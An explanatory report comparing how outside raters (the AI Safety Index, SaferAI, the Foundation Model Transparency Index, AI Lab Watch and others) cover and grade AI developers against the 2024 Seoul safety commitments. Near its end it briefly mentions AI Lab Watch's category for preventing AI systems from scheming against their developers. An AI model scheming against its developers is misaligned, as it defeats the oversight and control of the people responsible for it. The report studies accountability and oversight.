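# Uneven coverage of AI developers by external safety ratings and watchdogs

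## What did AI developers promise at Seoul, and what is an external safety rating?

An external safety rating is a published comparison in which an outside body scores AI companies on how they handle the risks of their systems. Nonprofits and university researchers produce these ratings, mostly from documents that the companies choose to release. The ratings have no legal force. A tracker is a looser form of monitoring that lists which companies have done what they promised, sometimes with a grade.

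On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The companies voluntarily pledged to publish how they would keep their most capable models from causing severe harm. Four more joined in February 2025. Not every rater takes its companies from this list. A panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two of the nine, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed the Seoul commitments, and 13 of the 20 signatories got no grade.

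### The text of the commitments

The commitments consist of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The only commitment with a deadline is in the preamble, where each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's document on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research nonprofit that works on testing advanced models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

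In paragraphs I to V, the companies promise to assess risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model comes to them. For example, the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, includes a threshold for models that could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon. Signatories also promise to explain how they set their thresholds and to describe their mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned parameters a thief would need to run the model).

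The strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is that the company will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

Paragraphs VI to VIII concern accountability. Signatories will assign roles and resources internally and will be publicly transparent about how they implement these and the earlier commitments. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. Under a literal reading, a company could satisfy that paragraph by explaining that no outsider takes part.

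Separately from the framework, the signatories affirmed a list of current good practices. These include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound. Several of these practices are also indicators in the AI Safety Index.

Some of the wording makes the promise harder to check. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can both comply while accepting quite different risks. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The commitments apply only to "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory with less capable models could plausibly argue that most of the paragraphs do not yet bind it. The duty to publish a framework has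 no such explicit exemption, but the text does not specify how much a company without a frontier model would have to include.

### Who signed, and who did not

The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the 16 original signatories. The other four joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a note from that date about additional organisations, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them.

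| Home country | Original signatories (May 2024) | Later signatories (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

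The group is mixed. Nvidia mainly designs chips. Magic is a Californian start-up that wants to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and programming. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models, while MiniMax makes multimodal models and character chatbots. The Technology Innovation Institute is a research organisation that releases its language models openly. A rater checking whether developers kept their promises would have to assess all of them, though one interested only in the most capable models would have little reason to assess several of them.

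DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from the table because neither signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute still recorded both as "Not Signed" in its July 2026 edition. Alibaba has a financial link to the commitments through MiniMax, which it has backed, and Zhipu AI, which companies in its group have backed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in December 2024 DeepSeek joined 16 other Chinese companies in a domestic set of AI safety commitments with language similar to Seoul's, including on red-teaming for severe threats. Unlike Zhipu AI and Mistral, DeepSeek never made the Seoul promise to publish a framework, so it has not broken it.

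### A promise without an inspector

The Seoul text does not assign anyone to check whether developers keep their commitments, and it contains no reporting form, complaints procedure or penalty. In the government's press release, Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. In the same release, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

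There was already reason to doubt that developers would keep voluntary promises. Shortly before Computer Weekly published *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at the previous summit. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

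*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments, including those made at Seoul, as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two, because companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. One of its examples is OpenAI, which in mid-2024 dissolved the team responsible for controlling future, much more capable systems, when no accountability mechanism existed to respond.

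*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent secretariat for the summit series, which would follow up with companies between meetings. At the time, each host government supplied the secretariat for its own summit. Regulators have since gained some authority of their own through instruments such as California's frontier AI law and the EU Code of Practice, but nonprofits, academics and journalists checked whether companies kept the Seoul promise.

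### Three things an outsider can check

An outsider can check whether a framework exists, what it says, and what the company actually does. These checks differ a good deal in difficulty.

Checking whether a signatory has published a safety framework is mostly simple. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has 12 published frameworks and names six signatories that have published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify, and METR puts them in neither group. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to keep the promise, a total that is reached only by including IBM and Samsung.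 This stricter count seems better here because the promise was for a framework about severe risks from frontier models. It gives eight non-publishers, meaning signatories without a published framework of that kind.

Checking what a framework contains takes more work than checking that it exists, because a published framework can leave out most of what its developer promised. The Seoul promise covers conditions for halting both deployment and development. In December 2025, METR tallied the elements of the 12 published frameworks and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's had neither, and only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

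What companies promise also changes over time. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. It is arguable whether this breaches the Seoul commitments, which let companies revise their approach if they explain why. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that without change logs and stated reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. They also found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" to decisions as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

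Conduct is the hardest to check and matters most. A company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or run careful tests and never write them up. Outsiders can read the reports that companies issue with new models, run safety tests on released products, send questionnaires, and draw on journalists and whistleblowers, but they still can't see much of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its 2026 entry for Anthropic describes the framework as substantially implemented, based on Anthropic's own answer to the institute's survey. The signatories specifically promised security for unreleased model weights, but the institute cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it.

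### The raters

Six outside bodies do most of the work that matters here, and each decides by its own rule which companies to cover.

METR, which also researches model testing, keeps the list of published frameworks and states that listing a framework does not endorse its substance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories just after the Paris deadline and gave none of them above a B-. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, scores the content of frameworks in percentages. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice and 100% means exemplary implementation.

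The other three are not limited to safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies from A to F in six domains, including safety frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an index produced by an academic team, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, so a high score is direct evidence of openness but only indirect evidence of safety. For AI Lab Watch, one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, listed what AI companies ought to do and scored some of them against the list. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he did not feel great about the numbers and called the site mostly a collection of information. He last updated the site in September 2025.

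## Which developers does each rating cover, and how are they chosen?

The six raters chose their companies separately, and no two lists are the same. Some chose companies by the strength of their models, one by whether they had published a safety framework, one partly by whether they would cooperate, and two by whether they had signed the Seoul commitments. The table below covers the 20 signatories and the two prominent Chinese developers that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its columns have different dates, spanning 17 months. Where a rater assessed a division, such as Google DeepMind or Alibaba Cloud, the table counts the parent company.

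| Developer | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | SaferAI ratings (2025) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | Seoul Commitment Tracker (February 2025) | METR's list (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Framework |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Framework |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Framework |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Framework |
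| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Framework |
| Amazon | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Framework |
| Microsoft | – | Yes | Declined | Yes | Yes | Framework |
| Mistral AI | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | No framework |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Yes | – | No reply | – | Yes | No framework |
| Cohere | – | Yes | Declined | – | Yes | Framework |
| G42 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Framework |
| Naver | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Framework |
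| IBM | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Summary of practices |
| Magic | – | Yes | – | – | – | Framework |
| Nvidia | – | Yes | Declined | – | – | Framework |
| Inflection AI | – | – | – | – | Yes | No framework |
| Samsung Electronics | – | – | – | – | Yes | On-device framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | – | – | – | – | Yes | No framework |
| 01.AI | – | – | Declined | – | – | No framework |
| MiniMax | – | – | – | – | – | No framework |
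| *Alibaba (not a signatory)* | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Not listed |
| *DeepSeek (not a signatory)* | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Not listed |

The AI Safety Index covers seven of the 20 signatories, SaferAI covers 12, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers eight. These are the three most detailed ratings, and together they cover 15 signatories. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are in all three. Amazon and Mistral are in two, and eight others are in one. The remaining five, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, are in none. Samsung's safety framework covers only AI that runs on its devices, and the other four have not published one.

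The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker filled part of the gap in February 2025 by grading Inflection AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. That leaves 01.AI and MiniMax without a grade in any column. DeepSeek made no commitments at Seoul but has been in three of the five graded comparisons, while 12 of the signatories have been in fewer than three.

Coverage is also lower outside the United States. Ten of the 11 American signatories are in at least one of the three detailed ratings, compared with five of the nine signatories based elsewhere. The five companies that appear in all three ratings are American.

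### Choosing by capability

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the AI Safety Index, adding one company in each edition after the first and removing none. The first, in December 2024, graded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. The institute added DeepSeek in July 2025, citing its efficient training methods and its growing influence in China. It added Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026.

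All six original companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but Mistral was the only one of the three newcomers that had. Over its first three editions, the Index grew from six companies to eight without adding another signatory. The institute does not consider signing when it selects companies. Adherence to the commitments is one of the 37 indicators that graders use in the 2026 edition, so it can affect only the grades of companies already in the Index.

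The selection rule has become more explicit over time. In July 2025 the institute said it had picked companies based on the performance of their flagship models, and had included two Chinese firms because it aimed to represent leading developers globally. It also required a company to have deployed a model with competitive results on public benchmarks. This excluded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build artificial general intelligence but had not deployed a frontier model.

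For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute used a more specific test. A company qualified if it had one of the ten best-performing language models on the LMArena leaderboard on 8 October 2025. LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Seven companies qualified. Meta did not, because it had no model at the frontier, but the institute kept it for one more edition in recognition of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence. The edition lists one flagship model under evaluation for each of the other seven companies and none for Meta.

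Under its 2026 rule, the Future of Life Institute considered companies' Arena rankings on 11 April 2026 and whether they were still investing in building and deploying frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. A company that used to have one of the most capable models can stay in the Index if it is still investing. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute used this exception to keep it for one more edition. It explained the decision in almost the same words it had used for Meta, which no longer needed an exception.

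A rule based on one day's ranking can go out of date quickly. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off, too late to count towards its selection for the July edition. This did not affect DeepSeek's inclusion, since it was in the Index anyway, but a company outside the Index that released a strong model in late April would have had to wait for the next edition, about half a year later.

Mistral was probably included because it is European. It is the only European company in the Index, and it was added in the same edition that introduced the requirement to include one. It could in principle have qualified in some other way, since the institute makes an explicit exception only for DeepSeek. Without Mistral, the Index would cover six signatories, as it did in every earlier edition.

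The geographical requirement does little to bring in the other signatories outside the United States. Chinese companies already represent Asia, so the rule gives the institute no reason to add Naver or Samsung from South Korea, or G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. It also gives no reason to add Cohere, from Canada, because OpenAI already represents North America. The institute says, though, that it plans to extend the Index to more regions and companies as the frontier changes.

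A rater with room for nine companies has good reason to choose them by capability, since the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models. But the leaderboard is a rough proxy for capability. It measures which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon. It also ranks models only relative to each other. Models have improved so fast that a developer well outside the top ten in 2026 may have a stronger model than any company had in May 2024, when the first signatories made their commitments.

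AI Lab Watch also concentrated on frontier developers, but one person chose which companies to cover. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the site as unfunded and unaffiliated and said he had evaluated "some frontier labs". He launched it on 30 April 2024, three weeks before the Seoul summit, so he could not have started from the list of signatories. By July 2025 his scorecard (Stein-Perlman, 2025) covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

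AI Lab Watch differs from the AI Safety Index mainly in covering Microsoft, which the Future of Life Institute has never graded. SaferAI scores Microsoft's framework, but of the comparisons in the table, only AI Lab Watch scored the company's wider safety practices, such as its safety research and its preparations against misuse. In September 2025, Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason. Nearly a year later, the Future of Life Institute still listed the site's last update as 15 September 2025 and that of his companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, as 1 September.

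The loss affects the AI Safety Index too, because the institute uses Stein-Perlman's record of published safety research as part of its evidence on existential safety. Its staff now have to add any research published since he stopped, and find research by the companies he never covered, which in the 2026 edition are Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai.

### Choosing by what a company has published

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies, including Mistral. Its researchers used every public document they could assess, such as research papers and system cards (developers' reports on new models), so they could score a company that had no safety framework. In the later study, Stelling and colleagues assessed only frameworks, so only the 12 signatories that had published one were eligible.

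They narrowed the evidence for the sake of fairness and rigour. A framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. Their example is Anthropic, which described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. If the practice is missing from its current framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the company still does it. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, which could tilt a broad assessment in their favour. Reports issued with new models vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

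These reasons are sensible, and the change added several companies that other raters don't cover. Of the three detailed ratings, only SaferAI's covers Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. Stelling and colleagues deliberately included the smaller developers so that good practices in their frameworks could inform those of other developers. SaferAI assessed Magic and Nvidia, which joined later, in the same way as the original signatories.

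But the rule rewards companies that don't publish a framework. Cohere kept its promise to publish one and came last in the study, with a score of 8%, while Mistral and Zhipu AI broke the same promise and have no score. Stelling and colleagues do name the six signatories without a framework, the same six that METR names. This exposes them a little, but the names appear in a footnote and not in the ranking. IBM and Samsung appear in neither the footnote nor the ranking.

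Only one of the three detailed ratings covers G42, and it comes from an organisation that helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this beside G42's name in the list of companies and again beside its score, but there is no other detailed rating to compare the score with.

The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026. Under the 2025 rule, any signatory that had released a framework by then would have become eligible, so the count of 12 may have risen. Z.ai and Mistral probably did not add to it, since in July the institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul promise, and the 2025 rule covered only companies that had fulfilled it. Publishing a framework would therefore make them eligible only if SaferAI were willing to include non-signatories.

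The two approaches produce lists that share only five companies. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) are not among SaferAI's twelve, and seven of SaferAI's twelve are not in the Index. This limits how much one rater can help another. SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its assessments, but its 2025 study has no evidence on those four companies' frameworks because they had no frameworks to assess.

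### Asking companies to take part

Unlike the other ratings, the Foundation Model Transparency Index depends on companies to fill in a report, which covers 100 indicators. Its academic team approached 23 companies for the 2025 edition. The team looked for companies with prominent foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) and tried to vary them by type of business, type of model and region. It left out developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025 and those that are not companies, which might exclude a research organisation like the Technology Innovation Institute.

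Seven companies agreed to submit reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had also taken part in 2024, when the team approached only 19 developers and received twice as many reports. The researchers compiled reports themselves on six more companies so that the index would not leave out some of the best-known developers. They chose Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe.

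*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that this left out ten developers, and names nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Five of the nine signed the Seoul commitments, and so promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry them out. Their absence from the Index is not encouraging, but it does not break that promise, because the Index covers much besides safety, such as training data and energy use.

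The researchers do not say which companies gave these excuses. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy to prepare a report, and a third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. That last argument is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

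In practice, a company could opt out unless the researchers thought it too important to leave out. Zhipu AI did not reply and has no score. xAI did not submit a report either, but the researchers scored it anyway because they considered its models significant enough. Companies cannot opt out of the AI Safety Index. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, and the panel graded them on public evidence.

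For the first edition of the Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies using public information, without first asking them for reports. The ten included Cohere and Inflection AI, neither of which is in the 2025 edition. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit the information themselves. Companies then disclosed things they had never made public before, but coverage came to depend on their willingness to take part, which fell sharply in 2025.

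The team approached at least 13 of the 20 signatories, counting the eight with scores and the five named as declining or not replying. The other seven are G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. One of them could be the tenth, unnamed company. The remaining six were apparently never invited, so their absence is not evidence that they are unwilling to disclose information.

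Five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index's 2025 edition did not sign the Seoul commitments: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Writer. The index therefore covers only one more signatory than the AI Safety Index, although it covers more companies overall. It includes IBM, which neither of the other two detailed ratings covers. IBM has neither a top-ranked chatbot nor a framework on severe risks, but it was willing to answer a long questionnaire.

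### Following the list of signatories

Only two of the raters took their companies directly from the Seoul list. The Midas Project kept to the original 16 and left out 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, which had joined only three days before the deadline for publishing a framework. It might have seemed harsh to grade companies on a promise made that week, although Magic and Nvidia both have frameworks on METR's list. The omission matters more for 01.AI and MiniMax, because no other grader in the table has covered them.

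METR is the only one of the six raters that covers all 20 signatories, and it gives no grades. It shows that MiniMax had published no framework by December 2025, but not how MiniMax tests its models or whether anyone there is responsible for safety.

The list of signatories is fixed in advance, so a company cannot drop off it by falling behind technically or ignoring an email. But a rater that relies on it alone will miss Alibaba and DeepSeek. The ideal list probably includes every company that made the promise and every company whose models are capable enough that it should have. None of the three detailed ratings comes close to covering such a list.

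### The work of adding a company

One reason is the amount of labour. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 criteria and gave quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for each score. Their explanations total more than 100,000 words for 12 companies, or over 8,000 words per company. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others reviewed all of it. Scoring all 20 signatories this way would require another 520 scores, most of them for companies with no framework to quote.

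The Transparency Index is even slower to produce. Two researchers independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators, then discussed the results with the companies in emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators. The whole edition took a year. For the AI Safety Index, the institute's staff compile evidence on 37 indicators for every company, which a panel of seven outside experts must then read. Each additional company gives the panelists more to read, and their load is presumably already heavy alongside their other jobs.

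Rating companies from a new country takes extra work. The Transparency Index team needed a Chinese-speaking author to read documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek that had no English version. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute added a section on Chinese regulation to each part of its grading sheets, so that its experts would not judge Chinese companies by assumptions drawn from Britain and America. Rating Naver, Samsung, G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute would require similar background on South Korea or the United Arab Emirates.

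AI agents are starting to reduce some of this labour. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, the Transparency Index team ran an AI agent alongside its own search for public information. On average, the agent missed relevant material that the researchers had found on eight indicators per company, but found additional material on 13. It did best on topics such as usage policies, where the information was scattered over many pages, and worst on training data and computing, which required close reading of a few technical documents. The researchers still had to check everything, because the agent also returned passages that looked relevant but were not.

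That experiment used Claude 4, a model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. A small team should now easily be able to search for the public documents of five more signatories. The search would help less with judging them, and it cannot find a policy a company has never published.

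## How are the grades worked out, and how far can they be trusted?

An AI Safety Index grade is the average opinion of a few experts, while a SaferAI score comes from a long checklist. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts disclosures, and AI Lab Watch recorded one researcher's judgement. These methods can give quite different results for the same company, though the results differ more in the size of the gaps between companies than in their ranking. The raters also share some of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

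### How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into a grade

The Future of Life Institute starts with 37 indicators. Each is a question about a company's record, such as whether it tests models for dangerous capabilities or has published a whistleblowing policy. The indicators fall into six domains: Information Sharing (ten indicators), Current Harms (nine), Risk Assessment (six), and Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability (four each).

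For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff emailed a 35-question survey to the nine companies on 20 April. Until 3 June, they also collected public evidence from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and the results of outside safety benchmarks. They then sent everything, including the five surveys that companies returned, to a panel of seven experts. The grading sheets fill 85 pages of the published report.

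Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives every company a single letter grade for it, rather than scoring the indicators one by one. The indicators have no fixed weights, so in Current Harms one reviewer could give the most weight to benchmark results and another to lawsuits over users' suicides. The grading sheets describe what each letter should mean. In Current Harms, a C is for "occasional moderate failures" with serious harms mostly under control, and an F is for widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, so different domains can have different graders.

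The institute converts letter grades to points on the American scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the mean of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the mean of its six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

Mistral's overall score is higher than its published grades imply. Converted to points, its five Fs and a D- in Information Sharing average about 0.12, but the institute gives it 0.33. The difference comes from rounding, because the institute averages the domain scores before it turns them into letters. It seems to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3) although a B- (2.7) was closer. An F can therefore stand for any average below 0.7. If Mistral averaged between 0.7 and 1.0 in Information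 Sharing, it must have averaged roughly 0.2 to 0.26 across the other five domains. At least one reviewer must have given it better than an F in a domain where its published grade is F.

Some of those points may have come from the Safety Frameworks domain. Mistral has no framework, so its column in the grading sheet quotes the Seoul commitments instead, marked as for reference only. The institute reports that the four companies without a framework still got some credit for signing safety commitments, so Mistral may have gained a fraction of a point for signing a promise it has not kept.

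### How much a small difference means

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the institute's December 2025 edition to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. The July report gives the grade as C in its scorecard but C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, which is correct under the institute's grade boundaries.

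A fall of 0.03 in OpenAI's grade is too small to show that the company became less safe. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have caused the fall by marking OpenAI a full letter lower in that domain. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use of AI. These changes could lower a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same.

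The order of closely ranked companies is also uncertain. Z.ai ranks fifth, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in sixth. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and Alibaba Cloud did not. Answering it is one of the Information Sharing indicators, so that difference alone could explain the gap.

Readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. It does describe one disagreement, in Governance and Accountability. Some reviewers found little to evaluate for Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A lack of evidence can apparently count against a company or slightly in its favour.

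The institute acknowledges several other limits. Companies control most of the evidence, so a secretive company can be hard to tell from a careless one. Safety culture is important but difficult to document. The Current Harms domain relies heavily on benchmarks, which don't measure many real harms, such as damage to users' mental health. The institute thinks this domain probably understates the harm products do. The trade publication eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), cautions business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, but recommends using them to compare how vendors govern themselves.

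### SaferAI's checklist

SaferAI's method leaves much less to each scorer's discretion. Stelling and colleagues took 65 criteria from established risk management, mainly in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and applied them to the text of each safety framework. The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones not yet on anybody's list, and how it works out the way they could lead to harm.
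- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model is approaching the limit.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, such as security for model weights and filters against misuse.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage. A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and it scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". The researchers weight the criteria by importance within each dimension, then average the scores for the four dimensions. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49% on the four dimensions, so its overall grade is 34%.

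| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
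| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Best practice of all peers* | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest marks that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. It would gain most in governance, where good practices exist but few companies have adopted them. The median company, for example, scored 0% on having an executive in charge of risk. There are few good practices to copy in risk analysis, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

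The researchers deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach, and they consider low scores natural in such a young field, so a score of 34% is not the clear fail it would be in an exam. The scores can also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its framework, and the company released a major revision in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.

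The choice of standard affects some companies more than others. METR notes that Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks emphasise domain-specific risks and do not focus only on catastrophes, so both companies were always likely to score low on a checklist about catastrophic risk. Cohere left radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework, arguing that research on how likely they are is still immature. Stelling and colleagues quoted this argument but gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying what it left out. Another scorer might have given the argument more credit, even while disagreeing with it.

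Stelling and colleagues admit that scoring involves judgement, particularly between 25 and 50%, though readers can check the published reasoning. A more serious limit is that they score companies' promises rather than their actions. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. The criteria also cover whether a process exists but not its quality, so a company could score well for having danger thresholds even if it set them far too high.

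### Counting disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it. A company scores on an indicator if it discloses enough information. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, with an average of about 41. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find, so a low score partly reflects how little effort a company made. Mistral's score fell by 37 points from 2024, a loss of more than two-thirds. Changes in method probably explain some of that fall, because Mistral had submitted its own report in 2024 and the researchers revised their indicators for 2025.

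### Why the ranks differ

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores vary so widely because the ratings measure different things.

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave companies percentage scores in seven categories and weighted the categories by importance. Risk assessment, mostly tests for dangerous capabilities, counted for 27% of the total. Preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers counted for 21%, and boosting safety research for 14%. Preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security counted for 12% each, sharing information about risks for 8%, and planning for 6%.

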